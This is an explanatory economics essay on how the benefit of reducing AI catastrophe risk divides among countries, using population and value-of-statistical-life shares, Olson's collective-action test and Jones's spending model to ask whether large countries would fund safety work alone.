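# National shares of the benefit from reducing AI catastrophe risk, and whether large countries gain enough to act alone

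## Why protection from an AI catastrophe is shared by every country

An AI catastrophe is an event caused by AI systems that kills a large part of humanity. Governments can make one less likely by testing powerful AI systems before companies release them, monitoring the laboratories that build them, or funding research into keeping them under human control. A government that does this pays from its own budget, but most of the people it protects live in other countries. The share living abroad is about 96 percent if the United States pays and a little over 80 percent if China does.

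A government that counts only the benefits to its own citizens may find that reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe costs more than their share of the gain is worth, even when the world gains far more than the cost. A government that cared equally about everyone would still fund the work. Economists have a well-developed theory of public goods that covers such cases, and a lower risk of worldwide catastrophe is an unusually large public good.

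### The two properties of a global public good

A public good is non-excludable, meaning that nobody can feasibly keep people who did not pay from enjoying it, and non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's enjoyment leaves just as much for others. A global public good has both properties across national borders. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war as examples, and contrasts them with goods that have only one of the properties. The operator of a satellite network can lock out non-subscribers, though an extra subscriber takes nothing from the others. It is hard to keep any country's boats away from ocean fish, but each catch leaves fewer for the rest.

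A lower chance of an AI catastrophe has both properties. Suppose American engineers find a way to stop a dangerous kind of system from escaping human control, and this lowers the chance of a catastrophe over the next decade from 2.0 to 1.9 percent. The United States cannot limit that reduction to Americans and leave Kenyans facing the old risk. Making Kenyans safer also doesn't make Americans any less safe.

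Reducing the risk takes computing power, research money and specialist staff, all of which are scarce, so a project that uses them takes them from another. Blomquist and colleagues add that safety techniques often make AI systems more capable as well, which gives a country a reason to keep them from its rivals. Such secrecy can limit how far one country's work lowers the worldwide risk, because a technique that never leaves American laboratories makes only American systems safer. Every country still shares in any worldwide reduction that results, though not necessarily equally.

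### Free riding between two countries

In this invented example, two countries of equal size, A and B, can each fund a safety programme that costs $10 billion. Either programme would lower the worldwide risk by an amount worth $8 billion to the people in each country. The total benefit of a programme is therefore $16 billion, so the two countries together gain most if they fund both. The table gives each country's net gain in billions of dollars.

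| | B funds its programme | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A funds its programme** | A +6, B +6 | A −2, B +8 |
| **A does not** | A +8, B −2 | A 0, B 0 |

If B funds its programme, A gains $8 billion by doing nothing and only $6 billion by funding its own programme too. If B does nothing, A loses $2 billion by funding its programme alone. Either way, A is $2 billion better off keeping its money. B faces the same choice, so neither country funds its programme and each forgoes a gain of $6 billion. This is called free riding, which means enjoying a public good, or hoping to, while leaving others to pay for it.

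Both governments may already be quite sure that the programmes are worth having, so better information would not help. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson 1965) made this point about lobbying. Even if every firm in a large industry agreed that the industry needed a tariff, a self-interested firm would have no reason to help pay for the campaign. Within a country, the usual remedy is to make people pay. Olson observed that no major state in modern history has been able to support itself on voluntary contributions, despite the force of patriotism, and that states therefore collect taxes. No authority has the power to tax countries for a share of the cost of the world's safety.

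The outcome in the table depends on the two countries being the same size. If A has three times B's population, each programme is worth $12 billion to A's people and $4 billion to B's, still $16 billion in total. A then gains a net $2 billion by funding its own programme, whatever B does, and B gets $4 billion from A's programme without paying for it.

### How likely a catastrophe is

Calculations need a numerical definition of catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and the main worked example uses the same threshold for an AI catastrophe. Many published estimates are instead for existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Humanity might lose 5 billion people and eventually recover, or it might lose control of its future to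 AI systems with far fewer deaths. The choice of definition can change a risk estimate greatly. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over a century, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5 percent, which is fifty times higher.

Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe from historical records. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, contrasted this with house fires in a May 2026 lecture, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction*. About 1 house in 300 catches fire each year, and insurers can price that risk, but estimates for AI can rest only on arguments and expert judgement.

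Ord estimates the risk from AI at 10 percent over a century, multiplying a 50 percent chance that human-level AI exists by 2120 by a 20 percent chance of existential catastrophe if it does. In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, another philosopher, put the risk before 2070 at about 5 percent, and in 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10 percent. More recent figures have not narrowed the range. Leigh cites a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in 2023 and published in 2025. They asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues three differently worded questions about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Depending on the wording, the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, and between 41 and 51 percent of respondents put the probability at 10 percent or more. Also in 2025, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner collected estimates from individual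 researchers and industry figures that ranged from zero to 20 percent or more.

The numbers are hard to compare because they cover different periods and different events. Growiec and Prettner's estimates give the chance of catastrophe once advanced AI exists, while the survey counts disempowerment, which need not kill anyone. Shulman and Thornley also pass on a warning that machine-learning researchers in an earlier survey changed their answers implausibly far when the wording changed slightly. Informed estimates seem to range from roughly zero to 20 percent or more, with survey medians of 5 to 10 percent, and nobody appears to have a reliable way to settle the matter. This uncertainty is less of a problem for deciding whether to spend money, because Shulman and Thornley point out that their case often needs only that the risk exceed some low value.

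### Putting a value on a small reduction

A government pays for a reduction in risk, which can be stated in percentage points or relative to the starting risk. A fall from 2.0 to 1.9 percent is a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, or 5 percent of the starting risk. The distinction matters when people disagree about the starting risk. A programme that removes 5 percent of the risk achieves a reduction of 0.1 percentage points if the risk was 2 percent, and 0.5 if it was 10 percent. Once the reduction is stated in percentage points, its value no longer depends on the starting risk. Disagreement about the starting risk then affects only the estimate of how many points a given programme can deliver.

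Expected deaths are the number of people a catastrophe would kill multiplied by its probability. If a catastrophe would kill 5 billion people, a programme that lowers this risk by 0.1 percentage points prevents 0.001 × 5 billion = 5 million expected deaths. The programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 5 billion lives and a 999 in 1,000 chance of saving none, so no one could ever identify 5 million particular people it saved.

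The same reasoning gives the risk to one person. Shulman and Thornley start from Ord's century-long estimates of 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war, which together make a 17 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. Spread evenly over ten decades, that is about 1.85 percent per decade. World population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so 5 billion deaths would kill at least five people in nine, and an American's chance of dying in this way within ten years is about 1 percent. That is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. For AI alone, the same steps give about 1.05 percent per decade for the catastrophe and 0.6 percent for each person. Spreading the risk evenly is a simplification. Shulman and Thornley allow that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade away, while someone who expects very powerful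 systems within a few years would put more of the risk in the present decade.

To compare expected deaths with a budget, economists use the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total a population will pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. If 1,000 people would each pay $5,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of dying, they would together pay $5 million to prevent one expected death, so their VSL is $5 million. The figure describes how people trade money against small risks, not what a particular person's life is worth, and a safety programme offers that kind of trade.

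Leigh cites a 2025 paper in which the economist Charles Jones used such values to ask how much society should spend on reducing existential risk from AI. Some versions of Jones's model justified spending 1 percent of GDP a year with no weight on future generations, and his baseline version with purely selfish motives justified more than 8 percent. But Jones was asking about society as a whole, and the calculation is different for a single government.

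### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Some groups can provide a shared benefit despite free riding. Olson distinguished three kinds of group by what each member has reason to do when acting in its own interest.

In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough from the shared good to make paying its whole cost worthwhile. Olson mentions the owner of vast estates, who saves far more from a property tax cut than the owner of a modest cottage. If the landowner's saving exceeds the entire cost of campaigning for the cut, he will pay for the campaign, and the cottage owner will get a lower tax bill without contributing.

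In an intermediate group, no member would provide the collective good alone, but each is large enough for the others to notice whether it contributes. One example, which Olson quotes from the philosopher David Hume, is two neighbours who own a wet meadow together. Draining it may cost more than the dry land is worth to either man, but both may keep digging because each knows the project will collapse if he drops out. Olson thought the outcome indeterminate, and held that such a group never gets the good without some coordination.

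A latent group is so large that nobody notices any single member's contribution, so no member has reason to contribute unprompted. For example, the small shareholders of a big company have the legal power to dismiss bad managers. But a shareholder who tried would probably fail, and if he succeeded, nearly all of the gain would go to other people, so the managers stay. Olson argued that only rewards or penalties aimed at individual members will get such a group to act.

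Olson warned against classing a group as latent just because it has many members. A group is more likely to obtain a shared good if its members differ greatly in their stake and if the good is very valuable relative to its cost. Both conditions plausibly hold for the world's countries, since China and the United States are much larger than most others and many lives are at risk. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that states may act as a privileged group, with a great power contributing to AI safety for its own reasons whether or not others do. They also caution that powers deciding separately may push one another into a race, which would offset some of the benefit. Even without a race, a privileged group can expect much less of the good than would be best for everyone, because the member paying for it will stop once further spending would cost it more than it gains at home.

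### Counting only a country's own people

The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), a research centre at Oxford, wrote that reducing disaster risk is a global public good in which individual nations will tend to underinvest. Ord, as Leigh summarises him, adds that preventing human extinction is hard both because countries must coordinate and because they must act for later generations.

Leigh gives five reasons why societies spend too little on survival. Future people cannot vote or pay for their own protection, and countries free ride on one another. Firms profit more from capability than from safeguards. The probabilities are unclear, and politicians get little credit for disasters that never occur. Only free riding between countries depends on how the benefit is divided among them. Leigh concludes that no nation can fully protect itself alone, which is very likely true, but a country might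 still gain from paying to remove part of the risk.

Much of the philosophical case for reducing catastrophic risk has rested on concern for future generations. Nick Bostrom, Ord and others have argued that extinction would be so bad largely because it would prevent an enormous number of people from ever living. Shulman and Thornley reply that many citizens care less about this, and that governments should do much more to reduce the risk even if only people alive today matter.

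A government might take a still narrower view and count only the lives of its own living citizens, at the value those citizens place on reducing their risk of death. Because it ignores foreigners and future generations, it will spend less than would be best for the world, but it may still spend a great deal. In the earlier example, Americans account for four percent of the 5 million expected deaths, or 200,000. Whether preventing those deaths would justify paying the full cost of a programme, with no promise of help from any other country, depends on what the programme costs and how much it lowers the risk.

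## How large each country's share is

The 4 percent in that example is the American share of world population. It is also the American share of the benefit if a programme lowers everybody's risk by the same amount and every life counts equally. If either assumption fails, a country's share of the benefit can be several times larger or smaller than its share of population.

### The head-count share

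Suppose a programme lowers the probability of a catastrophe by Δp, and the catastrophe would kill the same fraction d of the people in every country. A country of N people avoids Δp × d × N expected deaths, while a world of W people avoids Δp × d × W. The country's share of the benefit is therefore

F = (Δp × d × N) / (Δp × d × W) = N / W

Δp and d cancel, so a country's share, F, does not depend on the size of the programme or on whether the catastrophe would kill 60 percent of humanity or all of it. People who disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is can still agree on F.

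The table gives population figures for 2026 from the United Nations' official estimates, *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), as listed on the statistics website Worldometer. The EU row adds up the 27 member states.

| | Population in 2026 (millions) | Head-count share |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,477 | 17.8% |
| China | 1,413 | 17.0% |
| European Union | 448 | 5.4% |
| United States | 349 | 4.2% |
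| Japan | 122 | 1.5% |
| United Kingdom | 70 | 0.84% |
| Singapore | 5.9 | 0.07% |

The EU belongs in the table only because its members can pay for things jointly. If they do not, the largest share any member has is Germany's, at 1.0 percent.

The often-quoted 4 percent for the United States is accurate. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the American population at 342.6 million in July 2026 and the world's at 8.2 billion, a share of 4.2 percent, even though its American count is about 6 million lower than the UN's. The 18 percent often quoted for China is out of date. China's share was 17.8 percent in 2022 and 17.4 percent in 2024, and it keeps falling because China's population is shrinking while the world's grows. The UN counts Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan separately, and including all three would raise China's 2026 share to 17.4 percent.

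The UN projections for 2050, which Worldometer also uses, give India 17.4 percent of the world's people, China 13.0, the United States 3.9 and Japan 1.1. A lower share does not always mean a smaller gain. The United States is projected to have about 32 million more people in 2050 than in 2026, so a given percentage-point reduction in risk would then save more American lives, even though it would save more foreign lives too. China is projected to have about 153 million fewer people, so both its share and its gain would fall. A country's gain matters more than its share in judging whether it would act alone, since the share only converts a world total into a national one.

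These are counts of residents, not citizens. The difference is small for the United States or China, but *The Population of the World (2024)* (Pison and Poniakina, 2024) notes that the Persian Gulf states have large populations of immigrant workers. A Gulf government that counted only its citizens would have a much smaller share than its population suggests.

### The money-weighted share

A country's share can also be measured in money, using the value of a statistical life (VSL). The VSL is higher in richer countries because people there pay more to remove a given risk of death, largely because they have more money. Economists describe this relationship with an income elasticity, e, which means that the VSL is about e percent higher when incomes are 1 percent higher. In symbols, VSL = k × yᵉ, where y is income per head and k is a constant.

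A country's benefit from the programme is then Δp × d × N × k × yᵉ. Dividing by the sum of the same expression over all countries removes Δp, d and k, and leaves

F = N × yᵉ / (sum of N × yᵉ over all countries)

If e is 0, income makes no difference and the formula gives a country's share of world population. If e is 1, N × y is national income, so the formula gives the country's share of world income. Pison and Poniakina list mid-2024 populations and World Bank figures for income per head in 2023. The income figures are at purchasing power parity, so they allow for differences in what a dollar buys. On this measure, American income is 345 million people times $80,064, or $27.6 trillion. World income is $184.6 trillion, so the American share at e = 1 is 15.0 percent.

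| Income elasticity | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0 | 4.2% | 17.4% | 17.8% |
| e = 0.5 | about 9% | about 20% | about 13% |
| e = 1 | 15.0% | 18.6% | 7.8% |
| e = 1.5 | about 22% | about 15% | about 4% |
| e = 1, at market exchange rates | about 26% | about 17% | about 3.5% |

The rows for 0.5 and 1.5 are approximate because they group many of the smaller countries by region. The last row uses International Monetary Fund estimates of 2025 GDP at market exchange rates, which are about $30.6 trillion for the United States, $19.4 trillion for China, $4.1 trillion for India and $117 trillion for the world. The weighting also raises the shares of small rich countries. Singapore's share at e = 1 and purchasing power parity is 0.38 percent, five times its share of population.

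China's share barely changes as e rises from 0 to 1, because Chinese incomes are close to the world average, while the American share more than triples. The American share overtakes China's when e passes about 1.2 with incomes measured at purchasing power parity, or about 0.76 at market rates, where the income gap is wider.

Published estimates of e fall on both sides of those crossing points. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, estimated it at 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and slightly above 1 in other countries, and used 1 to calculate values worldwide. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, recommended 1.5 as one option for adapting a US value to poorer countries. An elasticity above 1 makes sense for the very poor, who must buy food before they can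 spend much on avoiding small risks. Because the estimates range from 0.5 to 1.5, nobody can say with confidence whether the United States or China has the larger money-weighted share.

The national values are just as uncertain. The US Department of Transportation uses about $13.7 million per statistical life in 2024 dollars. British transport appraisal uses between £2 million and £2.5 million, less than a quarter of the American figure, although British incomes are around 70 percent of American incomes. No plausible elasticity explains a gap of that size. It arises mainly because American agencies rely heavily on the extra wages that workers accept for dangerous jobs, whereas the British figure derives from surveys asking people what they would pay for safer roads. Viscusi and Masterman applied a single method to all countries and got about $9.6 million for the United States, $7.5 million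 for Britain, just under $1.4 million for China and $0.3 million for India, in 2015 dollars. Scaling from the Department of Transportation's newer figure with e set to 1 gives $2.1 million for China at market exchange rates and $4.1 million at purchasing power parity. For India, it gives $0.4 million and $1.7 million.

The right exchange rate depends on what the programme buys. A Chinese ministry hiring Chinese engineers pays Chinese salaries, so purchasing power parity gives the better comparison. If the ministry has to import computing hardware at world prices, market rates are better.

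An obvious ethical objection is that, at e = 1, preventing one American death counts for as much as preventing eight Indian deaths at purchasing power parity, or 31 at market rates. The same objection arose in 1995 over a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for the world's governments. One chapter drew on studies that valued a death in a poor country at a tenth or less of a death in a rich one, and developing countries protested strongly. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) instead values everyone equally, including future generations, regardless of age or wealth.

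The usual defence of a national VSL is that it describes what a country's people would choose for themselves. If the Indian government used the American figure, it would spend money on small risk reductions that most Indians would rather spend on food or schools. That seems a good reason to use the Indian figure for an Indian budget, but it doesn't imply that the world should care less about Indian deaths. Economists who want a fair world total can give a dollar more weight when it goes to a poorer person. If that weight is proportional to 1/yᵉ, it cancels the yᵉ in the formula, and the money-weighted share becomes the head-count share.

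The head-count share is the natural measure of how the lives saved divide between countries. The money-weighted share is the fraction of the world's willingness to pay that comes from one country, so it shows how far that country's own valuation falls short of everyone's combined. For the United States, the shortfall is much smaller in money than in lives, because the other 96 percent of humanity accounts for perhaps 75 to 90 percent of the willingness to pay.

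### When a catastrophe would hit some countries harder

Shulman and Thornley assume that everyone has the same risk of dying in a catastrophe. This is true by definition if the catastrophe kills everybody. But one that kills 5 billion of the world's 8.3 billion people leaves 40 percent alive, and there is no reason to expect the same share of people to survive in every country.

If a country's death rate is d and the world average is D, the head-count share becomes

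F = (N / W) × (d / D)

Suppose 5 billion people die, so that D is 60 percent, but only 30 percent of Americans die. American deaths are 105 million instead of 210 million, and the US share drops from 4.2 to 2.1 percent. A country with half the average death rate always has a share equal to half its share of the world's population.

Even if every American died, they would make up 349 million of the 5 billion deaths, so the American share can't exceed 7.0 percent. The same calculation gives a maximum of 28 percent for China and 30 percent for India. The minimum for each country is zero, because the rest of the world has enough people to account for all 5 billion deaths. The range of possible shares narrows as the death toll rises. If 8 billion people died, the American share would have to be between about 0.6 and 4.4 percent.

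The United States could fare better or worse than average, depending on how the catastrophe happened. An AI-designed pathogen might kill fewer people where hospitals are good and governments stockpile protective equipment. A breakdown in food trade would hurt the United States, a large food exporter, less than Singapore, which imports more than 90% of its food. Attacks on computer-controlled power and water systems could be worse for rich countries, which depend on them more. Shulman and Thornley's figures include nuclear war, for which equal risk is a doubtful assumption. They cite an estimate that a US–Russian nuclear exchange would cause a famine killing 5.5 billion people on average. Americans would face the warheads as well as the famine, while countries far from the fighting that grow plenty of food would probably fare better.

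For AI, the direction of the error is unclear, so equal risk is a reasonable starting assumption, not a finding. For any catastrophe that leaves billions alive, the assumption could quite possibly be off by a factor of two in either direction.

A country can also reduce its own exposure, which lowers its gain from prevention. If the United States built up food reserves and emergency medical supplies that would halve its death rate in a catastrophe, Americans would be safer, but they would gain only half as much from a programme that made the catastrophe less likely for everyone. A government that cares only about its own people may find protection at home more attractive than prevention, because it can keep other countries from sharing the benefits.

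### Differences in age

Some economists count years of life instead of lives. Subtracting a country's median age from its life expectancy gives a rough estimate of how many years a typical person has left. Using figures from Pison and Poniakina and Worldometer, this is about 43 years in India, 41 in the United States, 37 in China, 35 in Japan and 42 worldwide. The method understates the years remaining in every country, because anyone who has already reached 50 can expect to live beyond the life expectancy at birth.

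Multiplying each country's population share by its people's average remaining years of life, relative to the world average, lowers China's share from 17.0 to about 15 percent and Japan's from 1.5 to 1.2 percent. India's share rises slightly, to about 18 percent, and the United States' falls slightly, to about 4.0 percent. The adjustment for the United States is smaller than the uncertainty about exposure, so it is arguably not worth making. It matters more for China, where the median age is already 40.6 and women have one child each on average.

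Valuing older people's lives less is also politically awkward. When the US Environmental Protection Agency published calculations in the early 2000s that valued people over 70 at 37 percent less than younger adults, critics called this the "senior death discount" and the agency dropped it. Willingness to pay doesn't fall steadily with age either, because many older people have savings and good reason to spend them on staying alive.

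Age also matters because some people will die of something else before a catastrophe arrives. Shulman and Thornley estimate that 6.45 percent of Americans alive today will die in other ways within ten years, so they slightly lower each American's risk of dying in a catastrophe. The reduction would be larger for Japan, where 30 percent of people are 65 or older, and smaller for India, where 7 percent are. This barely changes the shares over a decade, but it would change them noticeably over half a century. If a government counted only the benefit to people alive now, that benefit would be smaller the later a programme took effect.

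### Why a country may care about more than its share

The calculations so far assume that a country loses nothing when people die abroad. That assumption is too strict, partly because those deaths do damage at home and partly because citizens care about foreigners.

Let a be the value that a country puts on preventing one death abroad, as a fraction of the value it puts on preventing a death at home. The effective share is then

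F + a × (1 − F)

If a is 1 percent, the American share rises from 4.2 to 5.2 percent and China's from 17.0 to 17.9. If a is 5 percent, the American share is 9.0 percent, more than double its starting value, and China's is 21.2. The effect is greatest for small countries. With a at 1 percent, Singapore's share rises from 0.07 to 1.1 percent, about fifteen times as high, because nearly everyone the programme protects is a foreigner. Singapore's share would still be much smaller than that of the United States.

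The size of *a* depends on the kind of catastrophe. Deaths abroad can harm a country's people by cutting off trade, spreading disease or setting off wars and mass flight. If an AI catastrophe killed billions of people in Asia and spared North America at first, Americans would still suffer badly, and most of the American interest in preventing it would come from these later effects. In an extinction, by contrast, *a* has no economic component, because no survivors are left to lose trade.

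If a catastrophe killed 60 percent of people everywhere, the survivors' economic losses would be small compared with the deaths. The American value of a statistical life is about 170 times annual income per head. If each surviving American lost half of a normal income for ten years, that would be five years' income each. For every 100 Americans, the 60 deaths would then count as 60 × 170 = 10,200 years' income, and the losses of the 40 survivors would add 40 × 5 = 200, or about 2 percent. That figure is too low, because life after such a collapse would be worse than the loss of income suggests, but deaths would still make up most of any sensible total. If the estimate of 5 billion deaths already includes Americans who would die in the famine and fighting that followed, those deaths are part of the 4 percent, and adding them again would count them twice.

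There is little evidence on how much citizens would pay purely for foreigners' sake, and it gives little reason to expect a large amount. The US government credits PEPFAR, its programme against HIV abroad, with saving about 25 million lives at a cost of a little over $100 billion, or somewhat more than $4,000 per life. That is about 0.03 percent of the American value of a statistical life (VSL). Adding that amount for each foreign life saved would leave the US share at 4.2 percent.

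PEPFAR gives only a minimum for a, because the programme saved lives cheaply and Congress might have paid far more per life if it had needed to. But Congress left many similar opportunities unfunded, so it probably does not value a foreign life at close to the American VSL. Perhaps a is between a fraction of a percent and a few percent. A value in the upper half of that range would matter a good deal for the United States, but it would not bring any country close to counting the whole world's benefit.

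### The precedent in American climate policy

US agencies have already had to decide how much of a worldwide benefit to count. When they judge whether a regulation is worth its cost, they use the social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Emissions from any country cause harm worldwide, so a country that cuts its emissions gets only part of the benefit, just as it would if it lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe.

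In 2010 a working group of federal agencies published a central estimate of $21 a tonne for the whole world, and said that a domestic figure should be between 7 and 23 percent of the global one. The group called this range "approximate, provisional, and highly speculative". The low end came from FUND, one of the group's three economic models, which estimated damage region by region. In that model, Americans received about 7 to 10 percent of the benefit of cutting emissions. The high end was the American share of world GDP at the time, which is the right fraction if climate change costs every country the same proportion of its income. This is the money-weighted share with e = 1 and market exchange rates.

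On those figures, a tonne of carbon dioxide did between about $1.50 and $4.80 of harm to Americans. The group still recommended using the full global figure of $21, because emissions anywhere harm people everywhere and the United States could not solve the problem by cutting only its own. Officials later added a strategic argument that a country that counts harm to everyone may persuade others to do the same. It would take evidence to show whether other governments respond that way, and they may respond differently on AI.

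The choice has switched with each change of party in the White House since then. The first Trump administration disbanded the working group in 2017 and had agencies count only domestic damage. At the discount rate most often used, this cut the estimate to about $7 a tonne, roughly a seventh of the earlier one. The Biden administration went back to counting worldwide damage in 2021, with an interim estimate of $51, and in 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency adopted a new central estimate of $190.

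The courts did not settle the question. In 2016 a federal appeals court accepted the use of global damage in an efficiency rule that makers of commercial refrigerators had challenged. In 2020 a district court in California rejected a domestic-only figure for methane, largely because the government had not justified departing from the earlier estimates.

The broader rules on whose benefits count are in Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to cost-benefit analysis. In the 2003 version, the office told agencies to focus on benefits and costs to "citizens and residents of the United States" and to report effects abroad separately. In 2023, under President Biden, the office rewrote the circular to give agencies more room to include effects on foreigners, for example where doing so might encourage other governments to cooperate. President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 version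 in January 2025, and that May the budget office told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse-gas damage unless a statute required it.

An agency following the 2003 circular could still make a case for a rule that reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe. It would count the 4.2 percent of lives that are American, at the American value of a statistical life of about $13.7 million each, and report the other 96 percent separately. Harm to Americans from deaths abroad would also count, if the agency could estimate it.

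## Olson's test for whether a country would pay alone

An American agency that followed the 2003 circular would weigh the benefit to Americans against the whole cost of a programme. Olson makes the same comparison algebraically in the first chapter of *The Logic of Collective Action*. He uses it to test whether a group is "privileged", meaning that at least one member would gain enough to justify paying the whole cost alone.

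### The inequality

Olson writes T for the amount of the shared good and C for the total cost of supplying that amount. The good is worth V_g to the whole group and V_i to member i, whose fraction of the group's gain is therefore

F_i = V_i / V_g

A member who pays the entire cost, C, has a net gain of V_i − C. When a country lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe, T is the reduction in percentage points, the group is the whole world, and F_i is the country's share of the benefit, F.

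Olson concludes that somebody will presumably supply the good if, for at least one member,

F_i > C / V_g

Multiplying both sides by V_g turns this into V_i > C, so a member gains by paying alone if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. Olson claims only a presumption that someone will pay in that case, because several members might be willing to pay but each wait for another to do it.

Taking the reciprocal of both sides gives a more convenient version:

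V_g / C > 1 / F_i

The left side is the world's benefit-cost ratio. A country gains by paying alone if the world gets back more than 1/F dollars for every dollar the country spends. The thresholds at the 2026 head-count shares are as follows.

| | Head-count share | Worldwide benefit-cost ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| India | 17.8% | 5.6 |
| China | 17.0% | 5.9 |
| European Union, paying jointly | 5.4% | 19 |
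| United States | 4.2% | 24 |
| Japan | 1.5% | 68 |
| United Kingdom | 0.84% | about 120 |
| Singapore | 0.07% | about 1,400 |

Olson noticed that the same threshold appears in Augustin Cournot's theory of firms that share a market. Suppose that production costs nothing and that a 1 percent cut in an industry's output raises the price by 4 percent. A firm with a quarter of the sales can make that cut by selling 4 percent less, and the higher price just makes up for its lost sales. A smaller firm would lose money by cutting its output, even though the industry as a whole would gain four times as much from the higher price as it lost in sales.

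The way one measures F changes the threshold but not the answer, as long as the world total uses the same measure. Suppose a programme costs $500 million and prevents 1,000 expected deaths, 42 of them American. At $13.7 million each, preventing the American deaths is worth $575 million, so the United States would gain even if it paid the full cost.

If every life in the world counts at the American value, the world gains $13.7 billion, which is 27 times the cost and above the threshold of 24. If each country's lives count at that country's own value, the American share might be 15 percent. The world total then falls to $3.8 billion, or 7.7 times the cost, but the threshold also falls, to 6.7, so the programme passes by the same margin. Applying the 15 percent share to the $13.7 billion total would wrongly credit Americans with more than three times the benefit they receive.

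### Share and absolute benefit

In both versions of that example, the answer depended only on comparing $575 million with $500 million. Olson acknowledges in a footnote that he could have made his argument from the individual member's costs and benefits alone. He kept the group's gain in the formula because he was studying how a group's size affects its chances of getting the good.

Suppose the number of people outside the United States doubled, and the same programme still lowered everyone's risk at the same cost. The American share would fall from 4.2 to 2.1 percent, and the threshold would rise from 24 to 47. But the worldwide benefit would nearly double. Americans would gain as much as before, so a government that counts only its own people would have no reason to change its decision.

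The smaller a country's share of the benefit, the wider the range of projects that are worth funding for the world but not for that country alone. For the United States, these are projects that return between $1 and $24 to the world for each dollar spent. The range is $1 to about $6 for China and $1 to about $120 for the United Kingdom. A country gains from funding any project that returns more than the top of its range, even if nobody else contributes.

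Suppose a project costs $1 billion and brings the world $10 billion in benefits, divided among countries by population. China would get $1.7 billion, so it would gain even if it paid the full cost. The United States would get $420 million, so it would lose by paying alone. If the project brought the world $150 billion instead, the United Kingdom would get $1.26 billion and could sensibly pay the full cost, even though it would receive less than 1 percent of the benefit.

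A country's percentage share of the benefit doesn't by itself show whether the country should act alone. It may be fair for a country with 4 percent of the benefit to pay no more than 4 percent of the cost if other countries are willing to pay the rest. If they aren't, the country has to choose between paying the full cost and going without, and going without may leave its own people worse off. Even a country with 17 percent of the benefit may not gain enough to cover the cost if the total benefit is small.

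Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, leaves out foreigners. In the model, a representative person chooses how much to spend on lowering a one-time risk of extinction, and the people who pay are also the people who benefit. American agencies value a life at $10 million or more, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each American, which is more than GDP per head of about $85,000. Neither figure depends on how many foreigners the spending would also protect. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) accordingly presented the result as a fraction of the American economy.

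Jones's model can describe the whole world acting together or one country acting alone, but the assumed effect of the spending has to match the amount spent. American GDP is about a quarter of world GDP at market exchange rates, so spending a year of it would probably remove less of the risk than spending a year of world GDP.

### Spending that a government can adjust

The inequality is enough for an all-or-nothing project, such as a testing centre that a government either builds or doesn't. But a government can also fund ten research groups or eleven. Olson therefore asks how much of the good a member would buy, as well as whether it would buy any. His answer is that the member keeps going until

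F_i × dV_g/dT = dC/dT

The left side is the member's fraction of the group's gain from a small increase in the good, and the right side is the cost of that increase. The best amount for the whole group satisfies the same equation without F_i. A country that follows its own interest therefore stops spending when its last dollar still brings the world 1/F dollars of benefit, which is $24 for the United States and about $6 for China. Olson adds that this shortfall is more serious when the largest member's fraction is smaller.

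The size of the shortfall in dollars depends on how quickly extra spending becomes less effective. Jones assumes that money can remove only part of the risk, and that each extra dollar removes a constant fraction of the removable part still left. After spending of x, the risk is

(1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × exp(−ax)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of it that money could remove, and a is the rate at which spending removes it. (This a has nothing to do with the weight on deaths abroad.)

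Neither Olson nor Jones made the calculation that follows, which combines Olson's marginal condition with Jones's formula. Let B be the value to the world of eliminating all the removable risk. Spending of x brings the world a gain of B × (1 − exp(−ax)), and the next dollar adds aB × exp(−ax). The best worldwide spending is the amount at which that next dollar adds exactly one dollar of benefit:

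aB × exp(−ax) = 1, so x(world) = ln(aB) / a

The country counts only its own fraction of the gain:

F × aB × exp(−ax) = 1, so x(country) = ln(FaB) / a

Subtracting the second amount from the first gives the shortfall:

x(world) − x(country) = ln(1/F) / a

The fraction of removable risk remaining is exp(−ax). This is 1/(aB) at the spending level that is best for the world and 1/(FaB) at the level that is best for the country, so the country leaves 1/F times as much removable risk.

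For the United States' share of 4.2 percent, ln(1/F) is 3.17, and for China's 17 percent it is 1.77. Each halving of the removable risk takes the same additional sum, so these gaps can also be measured in halvings. The United States would stop 4.6 halvings short of the level of spending that is best for the world and leave 24 times as much removable risk as that level would. China would stop 2.6 halvings short and leave about 6 times as much.

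The table uses invented figures and assumes that every $10 billion spent halves the remaining removable risk. It divides the benefit among countries by population. It shows the amount each country would gain most by spending if no other country contributes, first if eliminating all the removable risk is worth $10 trillion to the world, and then if it is worth $300 billion.

| Whose benefit counts | Best spending if B is $10 trillion | Removable risk left | Best spending if B is $300 billion | Removable risk left |
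|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world's | $94 billion | 0.14% | $44 billion | 4.8% |
| China's | $69 billion | 0.85% | $18 billion | 28% |
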